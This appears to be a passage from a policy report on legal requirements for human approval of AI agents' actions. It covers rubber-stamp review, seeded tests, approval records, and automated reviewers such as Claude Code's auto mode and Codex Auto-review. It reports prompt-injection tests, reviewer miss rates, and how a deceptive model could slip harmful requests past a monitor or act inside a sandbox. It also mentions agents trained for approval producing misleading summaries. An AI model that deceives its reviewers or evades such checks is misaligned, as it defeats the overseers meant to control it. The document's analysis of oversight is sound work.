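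Three years later, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automatic deactivations. The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company will appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

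The regulator took six years to issue the fine after the 2020 complaint, even though it found that nobody had reviewed anything. Proving that a reviewer was present but did not think about the decisions would presumably take more work. A company that wants to avoid such a fine therefore has a reason to hire someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

### The UK and California definitions

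The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful, but the Act does not list the qualities a reviewer needs. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* that its guidance is under review because of the Act. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, which covers police and other law-enforcement data, contrasts careful analysis of a decision with "a token review".

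California has the most precise definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. The definition comes from state privacy agency regulations that took effect in January 2026. Businesses that use a system's output to make significant decisions about people without human involvement must comply with the part on automated decisions by 1 January 2027.

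| Standard | What the reviewer must have | What the reviewer must do | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data and actually influence results | The ban on solely automated decisions does not apply |
| UK Act | Not specified | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |
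| California's regulations | Authority, and knowledge of how to interpret the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The rules on automated decision technology do not apply |

A regulator can check the second column fairly easily from job descriptions and training records. The third column is harder to check because it describes what happens in someone's head, and companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it because of what is in the last column.

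### What carries over to an agent's action

A law on agents could adopt California's definition with few changes. An employee who approves a database command should understand it, be able to look at the database, and have the power to refuse. The Amsterdam court's approach to proof is just as useful. It expected Uber, rather than the drivers, to provide evidence on whether its employees' involvement mattered. This approach suits agents because the operator holds all the logs, and a stranger whose booking the agent deleted has none of them.

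Other parts of the GDPR cases do not apply well to AI agents. A driver can complain, ask for data and explain an odd-looking detour, but when an agent is about to wipe a server, there may be nobody to interview. The closest equivalent is for the approver to check against something the agent does not control, as when a clerk phones a supplier on a known number before approving new bank details.

An agent may also need an approval every few minutes, while reviewing a driver's dismissal could reasonably take an hour. A class action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV and Uber Technologies Inc*, tests how far Article 22 applies to such frequent decisions. The claimants argue that Uber breaks the article's ban each time its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver gets it. If they win, it is hard to imagine Uber complying by having someone review every ride.

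Courts in these cases also looked at a few decisions in detail. A regulator that supervises a company with 200 approvals a day needs a way to assess them all together.

### Override rates

IMDA recommends that organisations audit human oversight with measurable indicators. One is the override rate, the share of requests that a reviewer refuses or changes. IMDA suggests a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

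It may also be a sign of a good agent. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests, of which 10, or 1 percent, are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 1% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses one request in 100 at random | 0.1 on average | 9.9 on average | 1% | 1% |
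| Careful but nervous | 9 of 10 | 51 of 990 | 6% | 90% |
| Refuses everything | 10 of 10 | 990 of 990 | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who makes no mistakes can have the same override rate as one who refuses requests at random without reading them. Both could satisfy a law that required reviewers to refuse at least 1 percent of requests. Such a law would also penalize a company for improving its agent, because once fewer than 1 percent of requests were dangerous, reviewers would have to refuse harmless ones.

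A reviewer who has never refused a request may still be careful. If 1 percent of requests are dangerous, the chance that a batch of 100 contains none is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For 300 requests, it is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so 300 approvals in a row would be suspicious. But this calculation requires the true share of dangerous requests, which the company seldom knows.

A change in the override rate is a little more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, suggests tracking whether disagreement with the agent declines over time or as its work gets more complex. As with the rising approval rate among Claude Code's users, a decline could mean that the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train an agent to win approval, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy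 to skim. Approval would then rise even though neither the reviewer nor the agent's actions had improved.

### Response times and unusual reviewers

IMDA's other indicators are response times and what it calls "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ markedly from the norm.

A very short response time is strong evidence of a rubber stamp, because nobody can read a ten-page contract in two seconds. A long response time is much weaker evidence of a real review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Reviewers could satisfy a legal minimum of, say, 20 seconds just by waiting. The minimum would also waste time on simple requests, which took people in Yan's experiment about eight seconds each.

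The pattern across requests is harder to fake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time grows with the complexity of the agent's operations. A reviewer who spends six seconds each on a two-line email and a long script is probably not reading the script. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. No experiment has yet shown that this identifies careless reviewers.

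A reviewer whose refusal rate differs from that of colleagues is worth investigating but isn't necessarily at fault. If nine reviewers approve everything and the tenth refuses 2 percent, the tenth may be the only one doing the job. Comparing reviewers also won't reveal a problem if all ten approve everything. Comparisons are unfair when reviewers handle different kinds of requests, such as refunds and changes to live systems, but an employer can fix that by assigning requests at random. Refusal rates should then be similar, and a large gap would show that the reviewers apply different standards, though not whose is right.

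All these indicators become less reliable once employees know their employer judges them by the numbers. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people start to aim for it. Employees can learn to wait a little before approving, open a file, and refuse a request now and then.

### Seeded tests

The catch rate is much harder to fake, but a company cannot calculate it from ordinary logs because it doesn't know which requests were dangerous. A seeded test solves this by putting harmless requests that look dangerous among the real ones. The tester knows that reviewers should refuse these requests, so the share they refuse directly measures the catch rate. The experiment with Anthropic's 1,053 testers worked this way.

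Airport software tests baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice. For human review of AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately wrong data, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025).

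A handful of tests is not enough. If a reviewer refuses 80 percent of the planted requests, the plausible range for the true catch rate depends on how many there were. These are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula:

| Tests | Refused | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

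Ten planted requests are too few to distinguish a reviewer who misses half of all dangerous requests from one who misses very few. About 100 give a usable estimate. A regulator could instead set a pass mark, requiring the reviewer to refuse a certain number of planted requests in a row. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90 percent of dangerous requests takes 29 straight refusals, because a reviewer who catches exactly 90 percent would manage that less than 5 percent of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). Showing a catch rate of at least 99 percent takes 299. Such a pass mark is harsh, because a reviewer who catches 95 percent would pass the 29-request test only 23 percent of the time.

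A reviewer who answers 200 requests a day, two of which are tests, needs 50 working days to complete 100 tests. Ten such reviewers would together complete 100 in a week. That is enough to assess the company's approval process, which is what a regulator mostly cares about, but not any one employee. The company would also need separate results for payments, shell commands and emails, since the average could be 80 percent even if the result for one of them were very poor.

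### What the tests cost and where they mislead

At 30 seconds each, 100 tests take only 50 minutes of reviewers' time, but writing them takes more work. An obviously fraudulent request would fool nobody, and employees will soon recognise a test they have seen before, so someone who knows the business has to invent believable requests and keep replacing them. The software also has to make sure that a planted action never runs, even if the reviewer approves it, and should reveal the test straight afterwards so that nobody phones a supplier about a fake change of bank account.

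An operator that writes its own tests can raise its score by making them easy, so an independent tester or the regulator should supply at least some of them. The results also have to include how often reviewers refuse harmless requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise pass every test.

Planting dangerous-looking requests to test reviewers also changes how carefully they look. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a company plants ten tests in every 1,000, its reviewers see something dangerous-looking about 11 times as often as before. They will probably look harder, which would raise the measured catch rate above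 what it was without testing. This extra alertness protects people but would probably fade if the tests stopped, which is a good reason to keep testing permanently.

Few companies will voluntarily test how many bad actions their reviewers catch. If a company finds that they catch only 14 percent, anyone who sues it can use that result as strong evidence, whereas a company that never tests can say it trusted its staff. A law would have to require testing, or at least tell courts to count the lack of it against the company.

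### Separating the reviewer from whoever benefits

A seeded test can show that reviewers miss too much, but not why. One common reason is that the reviewer wants the result of the agent's action. A developer who reviews a coding agent's commands has a deadline for the code, and an employee who approves a purchasing assistant's orders is waiting for the parts.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approval. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight. They ran no experiment of their own, but accountants have long divided work similarly, so that the person who requests a payment does not also release it.

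A reviewer who is separate from the work knows less about it. The developer knows why the agent is deleting a folder, but a colleague from another team has to ask or guess. Separate review may therefore suit payments, which an outsider can compare with an invoice, better than commands in the middle of a programming task. It also doesn't make the reviewer independent of the employer. The reviewers in the Dutch insurance example had no personal interest in any claim, but they took instructions from a company that did.

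### Does a human approver make a bad system look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. The research suggested that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green concludes that the policies fail to protect the public and make things worse by legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer concerns about a system by pointing to the human who checks it, and responsibility moves from the officials who bought the system to the employee who uses it.

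A company might give an agent access to its entire customer database when the agent doesn't need it, and defend this by saying an employee approves every change. If that employee catches one dangerous request in seven, the approval step has made the company more willing to take the risk without reducing it much.

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that there is evidence for the proposed form of human oversight, then submit both to public review. A private company will not hold a public debate about each new agent, but an approval law could still require evidence that reviewers catch dangerous requests before it lets an operator rely on those reviewers. This would address much of Green's objection, though I would expect most of what Green describes to happen if the law lacked that requirement.

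### The person who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the automation had left them with confusing information and little control.

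In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

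An approval law could leave office workers blamed for failures their employers helped cause. For example, a worker who has already answered 400 requests that day might approve one that destroys a customer's records. The log would show the worker's name next to "approved", but not that the employer chose the agent, its permissions, the number of reviewers and the pace of work.

Supporters of named approval can reply that somebody has to answer for what an agent does. A person whose name is on a decision has a reason to review it before approving. The victim knows whom to ask, and the company cannot simply blame the model. Engineers who seal bridge drawings accept personal responsibility for them, which probably makes the public safer.

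But engineers can decide how long to study the drawings and can refuse to seal them, so the reply is convincing only where approvers have similar power. A law can keep the benefit of a named approver and avoid most of the unfairness by leaving liability with the operator, no matter who approved the action. It could also require the operator to name the manager who set the reviewers' workload. An employee who deliberately approved a harmful action would still be responsible for it.

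### What an approval record would have to contain

The European guidelines on Article 22 tell companies to record how far a human is involved in a decision and at what stage. They mean a description of the process, written in advance. To judge one approval after something has gone wrong, a court would need much more:

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact tool call that the employee approved, and the one that ran | Nobody changed the action after approval |
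| A copy of the screen, with any text written by the agent marked as such | What the employee could have known |
| The approver's name, training, power to refuse and interest in the result | Competence, authority and independence |
| Files opened, time spent and any check outside the agent | Whether the employee examined the request |
| Requests already answered that day, and the number still waiting | Whether the employee had time |
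| The answer, with any changes or reasons | What the employee decided |
| The agent's next actions, especially after a refusal | Whether the answer had any effect |
| Recent seeded test results for the same kind of request | How often reviewers in this position catch a dangerous one |

Written reasons are the weakest evidence of a real approval. IMDA suggests requiring people to give a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action, which at least slows them down. But an employee can paste the same sentence every time or repeat the agent's argument, as most of the experts did in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues.

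A better method is to have the employee record an answer before seeing the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view first, partly because it leaves an audit trail. An accounts clerk could type the payee and amount from the invoice, which requires looking at it, and the software would then compare them with the agent's payment. This takes longer than clicking a button, so an operator would probably reserve it for large payments.

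Suppose the purchasing assistant has sent the company's price list to a competitor. The record shows that the request appeared at 10:42 and that the employee approved it two seconds later without opening the attachment. The employee had answered 211 requests since nine o'clock and had 60 more waiting. A court could safely call that a rubber stamp, because nobody could have considered the request in that time, and could see that the employer had made it likely. If the employee had instead opened the attachment for 40 seconds, looked up the recipient in the supplier list and removed a second file before approving, the court would probably conclude that the review was real and the employee made a mistake, although no record can prove that someone was thinking.

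Such records are also detailed workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse them to evaluate staff. A law could allow data on individual reviewers to be used only for testing, investigations and legal claims. The screen copies will contain confidential emails and customers' details, so they need protection too.

An operator might still keep poor records or lose damaging ones. The Amsterdam court's treatment of Uber suggests a rule under which a court treats an action as unapproved if the operator cannot produce evidence that a person examined it.

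## Can an automated check or advance permission count as human approval?

A law requiring human approval would have to specify whether an automated check or advance permission counts. Makers of coding agents have largely stopped asking a person about each action. Some agents now submit actions to an automated reviewer, while others act under standing permission, which a user gives once for a class of later actions. If courts treated an action as unapproved unless a person had examined it, much of what coding agents did in late 2026 would be unapproved.

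### How automated review became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, on 24 March as a preview for some business customers. All users could choose it from 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new coding sessions on most individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending that default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. Large enterprises had to opt in at first. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can return to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

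OpenAI added a similar mode, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a project and run commands without asking. Until then, a person had to approve anything that crossed the boundary, unless the user had switched the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user after the other 3, so a person answered 3 questions instead of 720.

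OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is technically accurate, because the sandbox keeps the same limits and the same actions still need approval. But whether that approval meets a legal requirement may depend entirely on who or what reviews the action.

### How auto mode decides

Most of what Claude Code does never reaches the reviewing model. As Anthropic described the system in March, an action passes through up to three filters:

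1. The software immediately allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and any action that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project, since the user can inspect those edits later.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the reviewing model.

That model looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, then against a few exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised it.

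The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewing model to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Its reviewer treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

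Auto mode also covers the case where an engineer's upload command has already been approved and a colleague then makes the repository public, so the same command starts publishing code. The reviewer now checks before each upload whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve some actions, chiefly sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Claude Code also has a short list of actions that it won't approve automatically, such as commands it recognises as deleting critical folders.

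When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, as when a script runs the agent overnight, the software ends the process.

The second look makes auto mode less annoying and less safe, as Anthropic's March tests show:

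| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 from employees' work) | Dangerous actions missed (52 from real sessions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With the quick answer alone, auto mode would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and few people would have kept it on. The second look reduced that to about 40 but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March, so the exact rates are out of date, but any vendor has to weigh blocking fewer ordinary actions against missing more dangerous ones. If a law accepted automated review without setting a minimum catch rate, vendors would choose that balance themselves, under pressure from customers who complain about interruptions far more often than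 about near misses.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic hired two outside groups and published their results itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and withheld others. Anthropic then revised the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

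That is good evidence that the revision helped in general, not only on the examples Apollo had supplied. The newly missed attacks matter to a regulator because they show that a test of one version does not certify the next. We can also infer little about ordinary work from the 7 percent figure, since Apollo built its cases to make the reviewer fail.

The second group, Trajectory Labs, wrote 72 scenarios that hid malicious instructions in material agents would read, and ran each one ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the checks turned off, so the agents' own resistance left the reviewer almost nothing to catch. The Codex result is better evidence of what review adds. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and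 5.8 percent of the time with Auto-review, so the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn users that it does not guarantee security.

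Anthropic advises that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which are the actions an approval law would cover first. So the company with the best published evidence for automated review does not recommend it as a replacement for human review of these actions.

### Standing rules

A user can also approve actions before the agent proposes them. The broadest way to do this is with a standing rule, such as "run the test program without asking". By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

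Many of these rules permit far more than the users who wrote them probably realise. Anthropic found that 5 percent of users allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules allowing programs such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can run any other command. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limit. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI, where people presumably understand the risk, wrote similarly broad rules.

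A broad "always allow" rule is a poor record of approval. A user who clicked "always allow" to stop a prompt about a spelling checker has, on paper, also approved a script that deletes a database six weeks later. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while running and keeps only the narrow ones. A law should likewise count a standing rule as approval only if someone reading it could tell what it allows the agent to do.

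### Approval of a plan

An agent can instead present a plan and ask for approval before it starts work. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts, which suggests that people do read plans. A plan appears once per task, in ordinary language, while the user is already thinking about it.

The 39 percent figure shows that users engage with plans, but not that they catch more danger. A user may reject a plan because it picks the wrong design or misses half the job, while most single prompts concern harmless commands that nobody should refuse. No published test has hidden a dangerous step in a plan to see how many people notice it.

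Plans also leave out details. The purchasing assistant might propose to request three quotes, choose the cheapest supplier and place an order. An employee who approves this plan has not seen the supplier's name, the price or the delivery terms, because the agent has not yet requested the quotes. The agent may also depart from the plan when a step fails. Plan approval could satisfy a legal requirement only if software compared each later tool call with the plan and stopped any high-impact action that the plan did not specify. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before they approve it, so the employee could add "no order above $2,000", a limit that the software could enforce.

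### Signed payment mandates

A signed mandate is the narrowest form of advance permission. It fixes what the agent may pay, to whom and during what period, and a digital signature shows who agreed to it. Terminal 3's human resources director issues such a mandate before each payroll run, as a credential that is valid for one pay cycle, sets the rates for government contributions and caps the combined bank transfer. The agent manages the run using reference codes instead of names. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside the sealed hardware that enforces the limits, so an attacker who controls the agent cannot steal them from it.

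The director approves the limits, not the individual payments. Suppose base salaries total $500,000 and the ceiling is $510,000. If the agent miscalculates one person's expenses and overpays them by $3,000, the transfer can stay under the ceiling and go through. EU payment law requires dynamic linking, under which a payer has to see the exact total.

Still, the mandate has most of the features a court would want in an approval. A named person with authority made a specific decision shortly before the payment, the possible loss has a known maximum, and the permission expires. The payees are the company's own staff, so the company can usually recover an overpayment the next month. A mandate that let an agent pay any new supplier up to $510,000 would have the same form but give much less protection.

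### Predicting what the user would decide

Some researchers want software to learn a person's habits and answer permission requests as that person would. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. They then built a model that predicts each person's answers from their own earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences.

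The model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used for testing, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 69.3 percent. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the model scored 66.9 percent, slightly worse than always answering yes. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, the model scored 77.7 percent.

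The average obscures errors that would matter under a legal approval requirement. The model allowed 15.2 percent of the sharing that people had refused. It did worst on some of the most sensitive data, with 59.1 percent accuracy on payment details, where it mostly refused sharing that users would have permitted. When it answered only the requests on which it was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it answered only 25.9 percent of requests and left the rest to the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues also counted only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out one-time decisions, which are probably harder to predict. The study covers only data sharing, not actions such as deletions or payments.

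Even a program that perfectly predicted a user's decisions would be a flawed safeguard, because it would reproduce the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78 percent of the time. A program that imitated them would do the same, and faster. It could reasonably be used to choose which requests a person reviews first, but it could not supply that person's consent, because someone who would probably agree has not yet agreed.

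### Does the better detector satisfy the rule?

If a law requires human approval of high-impact actions and an operator uses an automated reviewer instead, the operator can argue that the law exists to prevent harm. In Anthropic's experiment, the software stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The operator could therefore say that insisting on a person would follow the statute's wording but allow more harm, such as deleted databases.

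This argument is hard to rebut for actions that endanger outsiders. If an agent removes a customer from a gym's waiting list, the customer gains nothing from a human having clicked "approve", because the user's consent isn't the customer's. The customer only needs someone or something to stop the deletion.

Consent matters when an action commits the person who approves it. The purchasing assistant might propose an order for 10,000 parts from an honest supplier at a fair price. A check for danger would find nothing wrong, but someone at the company must still decide whether it wants the parts. If nobody has, a reviewing model cannot find that decision in the conversation. Anthropic's own analysis of auto mode's errors supports this. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had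 asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the reviewing model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

A model can't pay damages, lose a professional licence or answer questions in court, so opponents of substitution also argue that human approval is needed to assign responsibility. But a law can make the operator liable without requiring human approval. The argument is stronger when the approver is a doctor or an engineer, who has a personal reason to refuse because they could lose their licence.

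Another objection is that a reviewing model may share the agent's errors. Codex's reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower task. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study in which Claude models graded code reviews by other Claude models, acknowledges that such evaluators can favour outputs like their own. If an agent deletes a folder because it misreads an ambiguous instruction, a reviewer built on a similar model may misread the instruction the same way.

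The March figures for auto mode fit this worry. The reviewer missed 17 percent of the dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted, but only 5.7 percent of invented data thefts. However, the two sets contain different kinds of action and the first has only 52 cases, so shared errors are only one possible explanation for the gap. People also tended to miss the commands that the software missed. Using a reviewer model from another company might help, and so might hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does. Codex's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages.

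Neither company's reviewer protects against an agent that sets out to deceive. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. A human approver would also have trouble catching either one.

### What existing rules accept

Purposes only go so far, because courts start with the words. Most of the rules that already require a person leave little room for a substitute:

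| Rule | Could an automated check replace the person? | Could permission in advance be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), on biometric matches | No, at least two people must confirm | No, they must confirm each match |
| EU payment authentication | Yes, under the exemption for low-risk payments | Yes, for trusted payees and fixed recurring payments |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, the decision would still be solely automated | Only through the explicit consent of the person affected |
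| California's health insurance law | Only to approve care, not to refuse it | No |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | No, senior officials must approve | Yes, they approve a type of weapon before its use |
| The model clause proposed earlier | No, "a person" must approve | No, the person must approve "that action" |

The wording supports those who reject substitutes for human approval, but payment law offers a precedent for accepting them. Under the exemption for low-risk payments, automated fraud detection already replaces the customer's approval on a huge scale, though only while the bank keeps fraud low and generally bears the loss for unauthorised payments.

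Payment law treats the detector as a reason not to require the customer's approval, rather than as the approval itself. If a statute defined a model's decision as human approval, the log would show "approved" next to an action that no person had seen, and a court could no longer distinguish it from an action that a person had approved. An exemption keeps the record accurate and makes clear who pays if something goes wrong.

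### Requiring both checks

A law could require both a person's approval and an automated reviewer's agreement. Security agencies already suggest something close to this for high-stakes actions, and IMDA advises organisations to add automated monitoring to human approval, including agents that monitor other agents. Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing that the software missed, so the human check is hardly worth people's time if its only purpose is detection. The reason to keep it is that somebody has to decide whether the company wants the action.

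The order of the automated and human checks matters. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and software that catches 89 percent of dangerous requests screens them first, about one dangerous request remains among the roughly 990 that reach the reviewer. People overlook rare things, so this reviewer would probably become even less attentive than one working alone. If the person reviews the requests first, without seeing the software's result, one in 100 is dangerous, and the software can still stop dangerous requests the person approves.

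If a person reviews each action before the software does, the operator also learns of a possible miss whenever the software blocks something the person has just approved. This takes less work than planting test requests, but it can't reveal dangers that both the person and the software overlook. People may also review less carefully because they know a second check follows, and no study has measured how much less.

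Someone also has to settle disagreements between the user and the automated reviewer. Codex handles this sensibly by letting a user approve one retry of an action that the reviewer denied. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer treats it as evidence of what the user wants, but can still refuse if its policy puts the action beyond the user's authority. A law could let the user make the final decision when an action affects only the operator's own files, but when it affects outsiders, a block should stand until a second person has reviewed it.

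Three additions to the model clause would cover these points:

1. A high-impact action may run only if a person has approved it and a separate automated reviewer has not blocked it.
2. A person may approve actions in advance if the permission states the kind of action, the recipients, the maximum total and an end date, and if software that the agent cannot alter blocks everything else.
3. The regulator may exempt a class of actions from personal approval if independent tests of the current reviewer show a high enough catch rate. The operator must record these actions as exempt and pay for any loss they cause.

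The second paragraph would allow the payroll mandate but not a rule that lets an agent run any Python script. Under the third, an agent that publishes open-source code all day might no longer need human approval for every change.

The exemption would be the hardest part to run. Testing costs too much for a small company, so vendors would have to arrange it for each new version of the reviewer. But Anthropic and OpenAI let customers rewrite part of the reviewer's policy, and OpenAI lets individual users do so unless their employer has set its own. A vendor's test would be weak evidence of how a reviewer performs after a customer has told it to trust every address on the internet. An operator that loosened the policy would therefore have to lose the exemption until someone had tested the loosened version.

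## Does requiring approval limit how autonomous an agent is?

Arguably, an AI system that can propose actions but needs a person's consent to carry them out remains a tool, however capable it is. If so, a law requiring approval not only catches mistakes but also keeps decisions with people. The claim is persuasive because a person's veto works even if nobody understands the model, and a model with harmful aims would need human help to achieve anything.

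Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward a well-known version of the distinction between tools and agents in the early 2010s, which is quoted in the online essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, but lets the driver ask for another.

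An approval law would make an agent only partly a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because his tool leaves every action to the user and the law would cover only high-impact ones. A purchasing assistant that needs approval for orders above $500, for example, shows each large order to an employee and waits for consent, but places small orders on its own. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for controlling what agents may do, gives different autonomy levels to systems that can only propose actions, systems that act after approval and systems that act alone within limits.

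### Proposals to keep AI a tool

Aguirre (2025), a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad scope and superhuman ability. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that companies should instead build "Tool AI" under meaningful human control. Such control requires people to be centrally involved in what the system does and not to delegate key decisions to it. Where the system acts autonomously, its developer must also guarantee limits on what it can do, state the probability of failure and justify that estimate.

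A confirmation button alone does not keep the key decision with a person or guarantee that reviewers will catch the agent's mistakes. An employee who approves the agent's choice of supplier may already have delegated the key decision. Reviewers' catch rates also vary so much between settings that a developer could hardly offer such a guarantee.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They rank systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks functions and their inputs, then decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

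This scale does not include approval. A coding agent that writes and runs scripts would seem to belong at the top even if a person approved each script, although the paper also favours "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. A legislator who used the definition would have to say whether approval counts as a constraint.

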